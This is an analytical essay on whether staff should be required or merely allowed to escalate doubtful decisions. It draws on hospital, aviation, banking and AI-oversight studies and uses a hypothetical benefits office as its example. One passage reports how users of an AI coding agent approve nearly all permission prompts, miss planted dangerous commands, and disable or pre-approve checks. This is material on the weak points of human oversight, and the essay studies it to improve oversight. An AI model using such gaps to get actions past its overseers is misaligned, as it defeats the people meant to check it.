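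### When half the ward meets a trigger

Staff ignore some triggers partly because there are so many. Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, studied 416 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital over two separate days. Within 24 hours, 46% of the patients met at least one trigger, and there were 559 triggers in total. An emergency team typically spends at least 17 minutes with a patient. If one person had spent 17 minutes on each trigger, the responses would have taken about 158 hours, although a senior nurse's check may be quicker.

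Staff coped by altering the threshold for 220 of the 559 triggers, so that the reading no longer required a call, and by making no call for 242 of the remaining 339. Only 97 triggers therefore led to the response on the chart.

Flabouris and colleagues also followed 206 patients through their whole stay. The patients met 3,440 triggers, about 17 each. Where nobody had altered the threshold, staff failed to call for 78% of triggers at the lowest level, 65% at the middle level and 40% at the highest. The most common trigger was a slightly low oxygen level, which occurred 658 times and led to 50 calls. Both cardiac arrests led to a call. Flabouris and colleagues suggest that alarm fatigue may explain part of the pattern. Repetition may explain another part, since a patient whose oxygen stays slightly low can meet the same trigger at every check, and a nurse who called in the morning may see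 no point in calling again at noon.

Altering a threshold is often sensible. Someone with chronic lung disease may always have a low oxygen level, so a threshold set for healthier people would trigger calls to a doctor all day. But hospitals don't always alter thresholds for that reason. *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* (Flenady, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 30 doctors and nurses in Queensland. One doctor warned against altering a threshold merely to stop the calls, and another said that altering too many too early left little room to notice a real decline.

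An altered threshold is harder to detect than a missed call, because an auditor who checks the chart finds that nobody broke the rule. Similarly, seasonal workers would meet the benefits office's payslip condition constantly, so a team leader might exempt them all. The software could then mistake a fruit picker's back pay for a pay rise, and nobody would have a duty to escalate. Recording a name, a reason and an expiry date with each exemption would at least prompt somebody to review it.

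### Why staff do not call

*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies that interviewed or observed 599 hospital staff. Many of the reasons for not calling, such as the fear of looking stupid, were the same ones the Ontario nurses gave for not acting on a worry, so making the call compulsory had not removed them. Some staff had also called before and been met with irritation.

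Eight of the studies reported staff shortages, and six reported that staff held back from calling the response team because it seemed busy. Workload can also prevent the trigger from appearing at all. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies, includes one in which nurses often failed to take readings on schedule at busy times and at night. If nobody measures the patient's breathing, the chart can't show that it is too fast. Similarly, a caseworker who never opens the payslips will not discover that one is missing, so a trigger she has to look for is only as reliable as her checking.

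In other cases staff knew about the trigger and disagreed with it. In another study that Difonzo reviewed, ward staff believed they had the situation under control in 52% of the missed calls. In a third, compliance was about 25% and varied with how important staff considered each criterion. Some staff in the synthesis by O'Neill and colleagues thought their clinical judgement was a better guide than the score. They may sometimes have been right, but if staff follow a procedure only when they agree with it, it is no longer binding and amounts to a general permission.

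Other staff valued being required to escalate. A participant in Ireland said that anyone who ignored the score would take the blame if something went wrong, whereas "once you call you're protected". In nine of the 18 studies, staff treated the score as a licence to escalate past a more senior person. A nurse telephoning a doctor she had never met could give the score instead of asking the doctor to trust her judgement. This supports the claim that a binding trigger makes asking for help less embarrassing, but interviews can't show how many extra calls it produced. Some junior doctors, however, complained that nurses rang someone and then considered their job done.

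### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines have a compulsory rule whose triggers are unusually easy to measure. By a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, a landing aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and with its wheels and flaps in position. If it isn't, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The rule is about stopping rather than escalating, but flight data can show afterwards whether the crew followed it.

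Flight crews seldom follow the rule to abandon an unstable approach. According to figures from the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those. Out of 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 are unstable and crews abandon about 12.

The foundation's report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots. Some had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around, and researchers randomly assigned each of them to recall one event or the other. Pilots recalling a landing gave an average of 2.4 on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed, compared with 4.2 for those recalling a go-around. Memory may have exaggerated the gap, since people who landed safely had a reason to remember the danger as slight. Reported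 fatigue hardly differed between the groups, so people can break a compulsory rule even when they are no more tired than those who follow it.

Many pilots also considered the rule unrealistic. Their answers suggested that an aircraft needed to be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but that pilots could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. Fewer than half of those who recalled an unstable landing said their company reprimanded pilots for such landings. Managers often did not know how rarely their own crews complied.

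The pilots had some reason to doubt the rule. Going around has its own dangers, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in one go-around in ten. Most unstable approaches also end in an ordinary landing, so the rule repeatedly seems too cautious to pilots, but those landings are a poor guide to the risk of a rare accident. According to one analysis of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway, a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

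Blajev and Curtis recommend rewriting the criteria so that pilots find them credible, which can include adding limited exceptions. An airline might require a go-around if the wheels have not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway if the crew agreed beforehand. An auditor can still check both time limits. The benefits office could similarly excuse a caseworker from escalating an irregular payslip if the employer had explained the irregularity in a letter.

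They also distinguish callouts that pilots make only when something is wrong from callouts they make every time. If a co-pilot says nothing when callouts are only for problems, the approach may be stable, or he may have missed a problem or be afraid to challenge the captain. If he has to make a callout every time, his silence is a warning. This is a reason to make caseworkers answer a question about the payslips on every claim, not only on claims that look odd.

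### Medication alerts and permission prompts

Doctors who prescribe by computer receive warnings about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Such figures are a standard example of alert fatigue, but some alerts should be overridden. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined alerts for American outpatients in 2014 and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. Trials have also compared ordinary alerts with alerts that staff cannot dismiss. Staff have to respond to the latter, but they may still do so without much thought.

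AI coding agents provide more direct evidence, because their permission prompts concern an AI system's decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent asks the user's permission before running commands or changing files. The agent has to escalate, and the user reviews the request. Anthropic says this results in "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" without paying close attention.

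Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

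The decline fits alert fatigue, but even the early rate was very low, so fatigue during the session can't be the whole explanation. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users had also weakened the permission checks, which was equivalent to altering the threshold. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

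The same people rejected 39% of the agent's plans for a piece of work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A rejected plan may have been safe but not what the user wanted, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the difference suggests that people haven't stopped reading altogether. A benefits panel might pay more attention to one escalation that sets out the whole problem with a claim than to six separate warnings about it.

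### Escalating everything

If an office punishes missed escalations heavily enough, staff may start to escalate too many decisions. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in banks, which must report customers they suspect of laundering money.

American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. This rule is easy to check, but criminals can easily evade it by splitting a deposit into smaller ones. Since 1996 banks have also had to report anything "suspicious", a word the authorities left vague on purpose. This second duty resembles "You must escalate if unsure", except that a bank can be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, and faces no fine for reporting an innocent one.

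A simplified version of the argument fits the benefits office. Let *F* be the penalty to a caseworker for an error she did not escalate, *d* the chance that the office later discovers the error, and *c* the cost to her of writing up an escalation. If the chance that the output is wrong is *p*, silence costs her *pdF* on average and escalating costs her *c*. She protects herself by escalating whenever

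*p* > *c* / (*dF*)

A heavier penalty therefore lowers her threshold. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the office discovers half of all errors. Suppose also that caseworkers can sort the day's claims as well as the calibrated software did earlier, into 800 with a 1.5% chance of error, 140 with a 10% chance and 60 with a 40% chance. The panel can review 60 claims, and if it receives more, it picks 60 at random.

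| Penalty *F* | Escalates above | Claims escalated | Errors among them | Errors the panel sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| 50 | 4% | 200 | 38 | About 11 |
| 200 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 3 |

With the heaviest penalty, caseworkers escalate every error, but the panel sees only three of them. The caseworkers still know which 60 claims are the most doubtful, but they no longer tell anyone. Takáts's model depends on reports being too brief to convey how suspicious the bank is. The office could ask caseworkers to grade their doubts, which would help the panel choose, unless frightened staff marked every claim as urgent.

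Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of each report they add. The ten minutes a caseworker spends on the form already work like such a fee. If the form takes too long, she keeps quiet. If the office abolishes it but keeps a severe penalty for not reporting, she has no reason to hold anything back. The model also implies, surprisingly, that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate serious crimes more thoroughly, which raises *d*, so a smaller fine is enough to keep the threshold where it was.

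In the United States, fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, as the model predicts, although prosecutions can fall for other reasons. Italian evidence points against the model. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. The inspected banks then filed more reports, including more high-quality ones. The increase came mainly after inspections that led the authorities to act, even if only with a letter of reprimand.

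The two findings are compatible because Takáts objects to excessive penalties, not to all enforcement. Where banks report too little, moderate pressure can lead them to report useful suspicions. Gara and colleagues also describe Unger and van Waarden's comparison of the Netherlands, where supervisors relied more on educating banks, and the United States, where they relied more on sanctions. Both countries moved towards letting banks judge the risk, but reports became more informative only in the Netherlands.

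Staff have less reason to escalate everything when the trigger is observable. A caseworker working under the payslip rule can show that she had no duty to escalate a claim because all the payslips were present and regular. She will trust that defence only as long as her manager accepts it. If he disciplines someone over a wrongly refused claim that met none of the conditions, her colleagues will conclude that following the list doesn't protect them and start escalating claims it doesn't cover.

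### Where compliance was higher

Staff in both Australian studies responded to every cardiac arrest and called for help more often at the highest level than at the lowest. Those triggers were rarer than the others but also more alarming, so the data can't show how much their rarity helped. Reporting also improved after the Harvard hospitals introduced their short surgical card, though the card was not the only change. Workload alone is a good enough reason for the benefits office to keep its list of triggers short. If 46% of claims met a trigger, as 46% of the Adelaide patients did in a day, caseworkers would have to send the panel 460 escalations a day, and they could get through their work only by breaking the rule.

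Whether staff follow a rule also depends on whether they believe its trigger finds errors. Before adopting a rule, an office can test this by applying it to past claims and showing caseworkers the results. If the payslip condition picks out 40 claims and 15 contain errors, caseworkers can expect more than a third of their escalations to be worthwhile. If a condition catches only one error in a hundred claims, staff will probably stop following it, as with the slightly low oxygen reading.

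Software can send cases on automatically, so that busy staff don't have to decide whether to do so. The laboratory systems that hold back abnormal results do this, and Blajev and Curtis think that automated alerts could be the most effective single way to improve pilots' decisions. Detecting a trigger automatically is not enough if a person still has to act on it. In a study that Difonzo reviewed, wards with automated monitoring had more complete records than ordinary wards, but their staff missed the required call for 81% of patients, compared with 53% on ordinary wards. Neither kind of ward had equipment that made the call itself, so the benefit of automatic calls on wards is still an inference. In the benefits office, the software could compare the payslips and transfer the claim itself, so the caseworker could not skip the step, but a badly chosen trigger would fill the panel's queue.

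Regular checking also seems to help. A couple of airlines told the Flight Safety Foundation's researchers that their crews complied almost every time, though they spoke off the record and the report doesn't explain how they managed it. The foundation wants airlines to set a target for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. According to Difonzo, one Australian hospital reduced delayed calls from 40% to 22% of patients over five years as staff became used to the system. But delays can persist even in a long-established system. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) studied a Portuguese hospital whose emergency team dated from 1998, and found that in 22% of calls the patient had already met the criteria during the previous six hours. That figure excludes patients for whom nobody called.

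A nurse in Queensland told Flenady and colleagues that other staff became more careful after hearing that managers had spoken to a new graduate about gaps in her records. Another nurse complained that auditors blamed nurses for charts without updated thresholds but never checked whether doctors had altered the thresholds correctly. An office that audits only its caseworkers would make the same mistake, because it would not check the team leader who exempted every seasonal worker.

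## Studies that compare required with optional escalation

Low compliance on hospital wards does not show that a binding procedure is worse than a general permission, because staff who were merely allowed to call for help might have called even less. An experiment could compare the two for AI by randomly assigning caseworkers to a "must escalate" or a "may escalate" rule, giving both groups the same outputs, and counting how many errors reached the panel, but nobody appears to have published one.

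Some AI experiments have varied something close to escalation, such as a second opinion or the power to override. Hospital researchers have studied escalation itself, but the triggers were vital signs, surgical events and drug orders rather than doubtful AI outputs.

### Second opinions on AI advice

Lu, Wang and Yin ran three randomised experiments for *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), in which online workers judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 20 reviews and was wrong on five. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's answer to every review. In the third, with 336 people, some could click a button to see another worker's answer.

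Seeing a second opinion every time made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but also less likely to accept its right ones. When the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points and rejection of right answers rose by 6. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. In the second experiment, with 516 people, the shifts were similar even when participants believed the second opinion came from another AI system. Accuracy fell significantly in two of that experiment's four groups.

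Whether such a tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If rejection rates changed by the same amounts at the benefits office, caseworkers would reject 6 more of the day's 50 wrong recommendations and 58 more of the 950 correct ones. That would not be worthwhile unless the second opinion came from someone more reliable than another caseworker.

When second opinions were optional, a little over a third of the people who had a button to request one ever used it. Those who did were not very good at choosing when to use it. In one group, they requested a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the other group, the figures were 43% and 37%. The difference between wrong and right reviews could be due to chance. Across everyone who had the button, accuracy was no better than without it.

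The one encouraging result came from the 31 people who asked at least once and received opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% among similar people who had no button, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. But these people had chosen to ask, and matching them with others on characteristics such as age and education can't remove every difference between the two groups.

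Lu and colleagues did not randomly assign people to compulsory or optional second opinions, so their experiments can't show which is better. The second opinion also came from a peer with no more authority or expertise than the participant, which makes it a weaker step than escalation. Half of the participants in the first experiment finished all 20 reviews, each nearly 300 words long, in less than three minutes, so few of them can have read the reviews properly.

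An office could also limit how many AI decisions its staff may change. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 vending machines. An AI system decided how much stock each machine needed. The researchers randomly assigned workers to make no changes, unlimited changes, or at most two reductions per machine. Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also sales by 1.19%. The limit cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers made better choices about which products to override. Experienced workers had the best results.

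The experiment was about overriding, and no group was required to do anything, but it suggests that scarcity can make people choose more carefully. The benefits panel's 60 places would allow each of the twenty caseworkers three escalations a day. That quota would keep the panel from being overloaded, but it would also stop a caseworker from escalating a fourth good doubt on a day when the software was making more mistakes than usual. A missed mistake would also do much more harm here than in the experiment, since it could mean wrongly refusing someone's benefit rather than putting too many drinks in a machine.

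### A compulsory second opinion before surgery

In a 2004 trial that did not involve AI, Fernando Althabe and colleagues randomly assigned Latin American hospitals either to require a second opinion before a caesarean section or to continue as usual. Doctors at the other hospitals could presumably still seek one if they wished. According to *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a review of such policies, the change in the caesarean rate was 1.9 percentage points lower at hospitals with the rule than at their matched hospitals, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 3.8. The reduction came from unplanned operations. The rule had no significant effect on deaths, admissions to intensive care or women's satisfaction.

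In a hospital where a quarter of births are by caesarean, doctors might need up to 250 second opinions per 1,000 births to avoid 19 operations, a small reduction for so many consultations. The type of case also triggered the second opinion, whether or not anyone had doubts. A rule limited to doubtful cases would require fewer consultations, but the hospital would have to define "doubtful". A lower caesarean rate doesn't prove that decisions improved, though it is reassuring that deaths did not increase significantly.

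### Pittsburgh replaces permission with a list

A university hospital in Pittsburgh moved from a general permission to a binding procedure. From 1996, staff on most of its wards could call an emergency team to a deteriorating patient, but many did not. They often sent urgent pages to one doctor after another until somebody came.

Foraida, DeVita and colleagues (2003), in *Improving the utilization of medical crisis teams (Condition C)*, examined four measures that the hospital tried over three years. Two involved scrutiny. Managers immediately reviewed every series of urgent pages, and staff responsible for a delay received feedback. Neither measure made a detectable difference. The other two were writing objective criteria for calling the team and publicising them through notices, emails and talks. Staff then called the team 19.2 more times a month (plausible range 12.1 to 26.3) and sent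 5.7 fewer series of urgent pages. Even if a team call replaced each of those series, more than two-thirds of the additional calls were for patients whose nurses would not previously have sent a series of urgent pages.

The criteria, which dated from December 2000, included a breathing rate below 8 or above 36 a minute, a seizure, and uncontrolled bleeding. The hospital made calling compulsory and followed up with staff who did not comply. Calls rose from 13.7 per 1,000 admissions in the five years before the change to 25.8 in the 21 months after it. Cardiac arrests fell from 6.5 to 5.4 per 1,000 admissions, but in both periods a third of them ended in death the same day.

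The trend seems to have continued. *Mature rapid response system and potentially avoidable cardiopulmonary arrests in hospital*, by Galhotra, DeVita and colleagues, reports 1,831 calls in 2005 for patients who had not suffered an arrest, or about 54 per 1,000 admissions, and 3.26 arrests per 1,000 admissions.

Without a comparison hospital, nobody can be sure that the extra calls prevented the arrests. Patients may also have reached intensive care sooner and had their arrests there, where the hospital was less likely to count them. The figures don't show how many patients met the criteria without anyone calling, or how many calls were unnecessary.

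The hospital's results are also hard to apply to the choice between binding procedures and discretion, because the hospital changed the trigger and the duty together. It went from "you may call when you think fit" to "you must call when the patient meets one of these criteria", without trying "you may call when the patient meets one of these criteria". Nurses may have called more often because they now knew what counted as a good reason. Scrutiny through individual feedback did not increase calls on its own, which supports this explanation. But it is hard to act on criticism for calling late if nobody has defined "late", so feedback might have worked better once the list existed.

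### The Harvard call list, before and after

The Harvard hospitals' surgical call list raises the same difficulty. The share of critical events that went unreported fell from a third to 2% after the four hospitals adopted it. The follow-up study, by Arriaga and colleagues, covered more than 200 events.

The later results also suggest that most of the extra calls were not needless. AHRQ PSNet's *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns* (2017) reports that the improved communication led to changes in care about a third of the time, roughly the same fraction as before. If most of the additional calls had been pointless, that fraction should have fallen. For 80 events, a third would mean about 26 changes from 78 calls, compared with 18 from 54 in the earlier study. The list would then have produced eight more changes in care for 24 more calls. This calculation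 is rough, and a change made by a senior surgeon is not always an improvement, but many offices would be happy to make three extra calls for each additional change.

The earlier study, *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services*, also gives reason to doubt that encouragement alone would have been enough. Residents reported that every attending they contacted was receptive. The researchers concluded that residents failed to call mainly because they saw no need to, rather than because seniors discouraged them. However, residents may have avoided the attendings they expected to be unfriendly.

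Besides introducing the list, the hospitals ran educational sessions and encouraged attendings to visit patients at weekends. Before the change, attendings visited on 42% of the weekend days that researchers checked. Afterwards, the number of patients who went without a weekend visit fell by half. An attending at the bedside is easier to consult, so some of the improvement in communication may have come from these visits rather than from the duty to call.

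### When the alert goes past the bedside

At both Pittsburgh and Harvard, somebody on the ward had to recognise the trigger and make the call. Hospital software can now read a patient's record and send an alert itself, and researchers have tested sending these alerts to different recipients.

Two randomised trials took place at the same hospital in St Louis. One, reported by Thomas Bailey and colleagues in 2013, sent alerts to the nurse in charge of the ward. The other, reported by Marin Kollef and colleagues in 2014, sent them to the rapid response team, whose nurse had instructions to respond within 20 minutes. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* (You, Jung and colleagues, 2021) studied alerts to response team nurses at a hospital in Seoul. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and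 Bellomo, 2017) studied two British wards where the system paged both the ward nurses and the response team.

In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues evaluated a more elaborate arrangement at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. A statistical model predicted which patients would deteriorate. Nurses working remotely reviewed those patients' records and contacted the hospital's response team when they thought it necessary.

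| Study | Who received the alert | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Nurse in charge of the ward | Randomised, eight wards | No significant difference |
| Kollef and colleagues | Response team | Randomised, 571 patients | 7.3% with alerts, 7.7% without |
| You and colleagues | Response team | Before and after, surgical wards | 13.1 per 1,000 admissions after, 12.7 before |
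| Subbe and colleagues | Ward nurses and response team | Before and after, two wards | 6.5% after, 8.1% before |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, who contacted the response team | Staggered introduction at 19 hospitals | 16% lower after adjustment |

Bailey's trial shows that an accurate warning may not improve patients' outcomes. About 10% of the patients who triggered an alert died in hospital, compared with 1% of those who did not, so the software was clearly identifying patients at higher risk. Yet patients whose nurse received the alert were as likely to die or go to intensive care as those whose alert nobody saw. The nurse still had to decide whether to involve a doctor, and may already have known that the patient was ill.

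Sending the alert to the response team at the same hospital did only slightly better. Patients went home after 8.4 days instead of 9.4, but intensive care transfers and deaths hardly changed. With roughly 20 deaths in each group, Kollef's trial could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths.

Cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2 in the British study, which looks much better but is less trustworthy. The researchers chose the two wards partly because they had high rates of arrests and transfers to intensive care, and unusually bad figures tend to improve without any intervention. Doctors also recorded more decisions not to attempt resuscitation, which reduces the number of arrests a team attends. The wards received new monitors and wireless sensors along with the alerts, so better measurement may explain part of the improvement.

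The new system also did not take the decision fully away from the ward. Before it was introduced, 755 patients reached a score at which hospital policy recommended involving the response team, and the team received notifications about 304 patients. Afterwards the figures were 747 and 365. The two groups don't match exactly, because some notifications concerned patients with lower scores, but many patients still seem to have reached the threshold without the team being notified.

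Of the five, Kaiser's programme has the strongest result on deaths, based on almost 44,000 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. However, the hospitals did not join in random order, and statistical adjustment can't guarantee that the patients were comparable. The programme also included agreed procedures for what the response team should do next, so the benefit can't be credited to the routing of alerts alone.

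When an alert goes straight to the response team, nobody at the bedside has to feel worried, interrupt a busy colleague or risk looking foolish. But the hospital loses what the bedside nurse knows about the patient. In Seoul, the software issued 7,523 alerts in about a year, and the response team acted on only about 15%. Around two-thirds of the false alarms were recording errors. A nurse who sees a patient eating lunch knows that a recorded pulse of 18 is wrong, but the software has only the recorded number. The share of false alarms caused by recording errors fell from 79% to 59% over the year.

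Ward staff in Seoul kept calling the team after direct alerts began. They phoned 253 times in the 16 months before the alerts and 231 times in the 13 months after, which is slightly more per month. Team activations of all kinds rose from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions. So the alerts seem to have added to staff judgement without replacing it, at least in the first year.

Kaiser's remote nurses could discard a false alarm before it disturbed the ward. This still relied on discretion, but the nurses had time to use it because reading records was their job rather than an interruption to it. The benefits office could do something similar by having the software send every claim with an irregular payslip to one experienced caseworker, who would pass the doubtful ones to the panel. She would need enough time for perhaps 40 claims a day, and her mistakes would affect all her colleagues' cases.

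### Alerts that doctors could not dismiss

Blocking an action until someone resolves a problem is more forceful than sending an alert. Brian Strom and colleagues tested such a block in a randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, reported in 2010. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. When clinicians in one group ordered the two drugs together, the computer displayed an alert that was almost impossible to get past. The other group followed usual practice.

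The alert worked as its designers intended. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed immediately, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two.

Four delays among 194 alerts is a rate of about 2%. The trial did not show how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, so the harm and the benefit are hard to compare. It does show that a needless escalation can do much more harm than taking up a reviewer's time. If delay makes each needless escalation three times as harmful as the benefits office assumed, the office's threshold for escalating rises from a 10% chance of error to 25%.

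Requiring people to respond to an alert is much less effective than blocking the action. In another trial that Strom and colleagues published the same year, clinicians who ordered warfarin with certain painkillers had to respond to a customised alert before continuing. They dropped the order in 25% of cases, while clinicians who saw an ordinary alert that required no response dropped it in 28%. Making caseworkers tick "I have considered whether to escalate" would probably have little effect.

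In 2018, Emily Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of unavoidable alerts, or "hard stops". They included alerts that let a clinician proceed only if a third party approves, which amounts to compulsory escalation. Most of the studies reported improvements in care. Few compared hard stops directly with alerts that clinicians could dismiss, but those that did mostly favoured hard stops. The reviewers also found delays to treatment, extra alerts and staff who avoided the blocked step. A caseworker might similarly learn to enter a claim so that it doesn't trigger the payslip rule.

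### From vital signs and drug orders to AI outputs

In these studies, explicit triggers and a duty to act together generally changed what staff did. Nurses in Pittsburgh called more often, residents at Harvard reported nearly every listed event, and doctors in Philadelphia abandoned risky orders more often. The evidence that patients did better is weaker. The largest improvements come from studies without random assignment, while the randomised trials found a small fall in caesareans, a slightly shorter hospital stay and, in Philadelphia, some harm.

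None of these studies separates the effect of requiring escalation from the effect of providing a clear list. The benefits office could do so by randomly dividing its caseworkers into three groups. The first would have general permission to escalate. The second would have the same permission and an advisory list of payslip irregularities. The third would have to escalate every claim with an irregularity on the list. If the second and third groups sent the same number of planted errors to the panel, any improvement over the first group would come from the list, and the office could leave out the requirement. Twenty caseworkers are too few for a precise answer, so several offices would need to take part.

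Until someone runs that experiment, we have to rely on the hospital evidence, which applies to some AI triggers better than others. A nurse can measure blood pressure independently of any opinion about the patient, and anyone can check whether a payslip is missing without trusting the benefits software. A confidence score, by contrast, is the software's assessment of its own work. The Pittsburgh and Harvard results therefore support the payslip rule more strongly than they support a confidence cut-off.

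Ward staff also get repeated chances to escalate. If a nurse doesn't call at noon, the patient's next readings may prompt her to call at four. A caseworker normally decides a claim once, and then the refusal letter goes out. Missing a trigger could therefore do more damage in the office than the ward studies suggest, even though a claimant's life, unlike a patient's, is usually not at stake.

Drug orders are closer to AI outputs in one respect, since the hospital stops a proposed action before it takes effect. But in Philadelphia software flagged orders that people had proposed, whereas in the benefits office a caseworker has to object to the software's recommendation, often despite a fluent explanation of why the cook is over the income limit. An abnormal reading supports a nurse's worry, while an AI recommendation gives a caseworker a reason to drop hers. A compulsory trigger might help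 the caseworker more than it helped the nurses, because she could escalate without claiming that the software was wrong, but no hospital study has tested this.

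## What happens to a case after it is escalated

Once the cook's claim has gone to the panel under the payslip rule, the refusal will probably stand unless the reviewer has the time to read the claim, the independence to form their own view and the authority to pay her. Much of the evidence on what reviewers add comes from breast screening, including some studies in which one of the disputed opinions came from an AI system.

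### Four rules and one panel

The benefits office could compare its options by counting how many of a day's 50 wrong recommendations the panel would review. The figures here are invented. Under a general permission, caseworkers escalate 25 claims, of which 10 contain errors. Under a broad trigger, such as any irregularity in the income evidence, they escalate 120 claims containing 30 errors, but the panel can review only 60. If it picks them at random, it sees 15 errors. Under a narrow trigger, they escalate 45 claims containing 18 errors. If they may also escalate anything else that worries them, they add 12 claims containing 4 errors. The other 13 claims they would escalate under a general permission already meet the narrow trigger.

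| Rule | Claims escalated | Errors among them | Errors the panel sees | Errors corrected, at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | 25 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Broad trigger | 120 | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Narrow trigger | 45 | 18 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Narrow trigger and general permission | 57 | 22 | 22 | 17.6 |

The broad trigger flags the most errors, but the panel corrects fewer of them than under the narrow one. The panel could review all 120 claims in half the usual time, but this would beat the combined rule only if reviewers still corrected more than about 59% of the errors.

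A panel large enough to review all 120 claims would change the ranking and correct 24 errors a day instead of 17.6. At the costs used earlier, 40 euros for a review and 2,000 for a wrong decision, the 63 extra reviews would cost 2,520 euros and save 12,800. An office with those costs would do better to hire reviewers than to keep refining its triggers.

The figures in the last column also hold only if the panel never reverses a correct recommendation and its decisions are final. If it reversed 2 of the 35 correct recommendations that reach it under the combined rule, the net gain would fall from 17.6 to 15.6. If the panel could only advise, and team leaders accepted three-quarters of its corrections, the net gain would fall from 17.6 to 13.2. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends giving reviewers both the authority to decide freely and the time to use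 it.

### How long a case waits

A panel that can review 60 claims a day will keep people waiting even when it receives fewer, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a claim's arrival to the panel's decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are in claims per day. With 45 arrivals, that is a fifteenth of a day, or 32 minutes if the day has eight hours. With 57, it is a third of a day, or 160 minutes. Adding the general permission to the narrow trigger therefore increases escalations by about a quarter but multiplies the average time by five.

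The formula no longer applies at 120 arrivals a day, because the backlog grows by 60 claims a day. By the third morning, the panel needs two full days to clear the claims already waiting, so the office can no longer meet a two-day deadline for new ones.

The simple formula assumes that claims arrive at random and that the panel takes them one at a time, in order. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version that allows for how much the reviews vary in length. Let *ρ* be arrivals divided by capacity, *m* the average length of a review, and *v* the variance of that length divided by *m*². The average wait before a review begins is

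*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × *m*

In the office, *m* is eight minutes. With 57 arrivals and *v* equal to 1, a claim waits 152 minutes and takes 8 to review, for the same total of 160 minutes as before. If every review took exactly eight minutes, *v* would be 0 and the total would fall to 84 minutes. If most reviews were quick but a few took hours, *v* might be 3, and the total would exceed five hours even though the average review was still eight minutes. The office might give claims involving foreign employers to a separate specialist, because a few of them could delay everyone else's.

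Each additional claim also delays the others. Going from 57 arrivals to 58 raises the average time from 160 minutes to 240 and adds 80 hours of waiting a day across all claims, only four of which fall on the extra claim. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise models of escalation that ignore this delay and treat each review as having a fixed price. In their own model, the organisation raises its risk threshold as the backlog grows and lowers it when the AI system becomes less reliable. The two adjustments conflict when the AI system is doing badly and the queue is long. If arrivals and unreliability are high enough in combination, no threshold can keep both the errors and the queue under control.

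If the threshold changes with the length of the queue, identical claims are also treated differently. The cook's claim might reach the panel on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Friday, which would be hard to explain to her.

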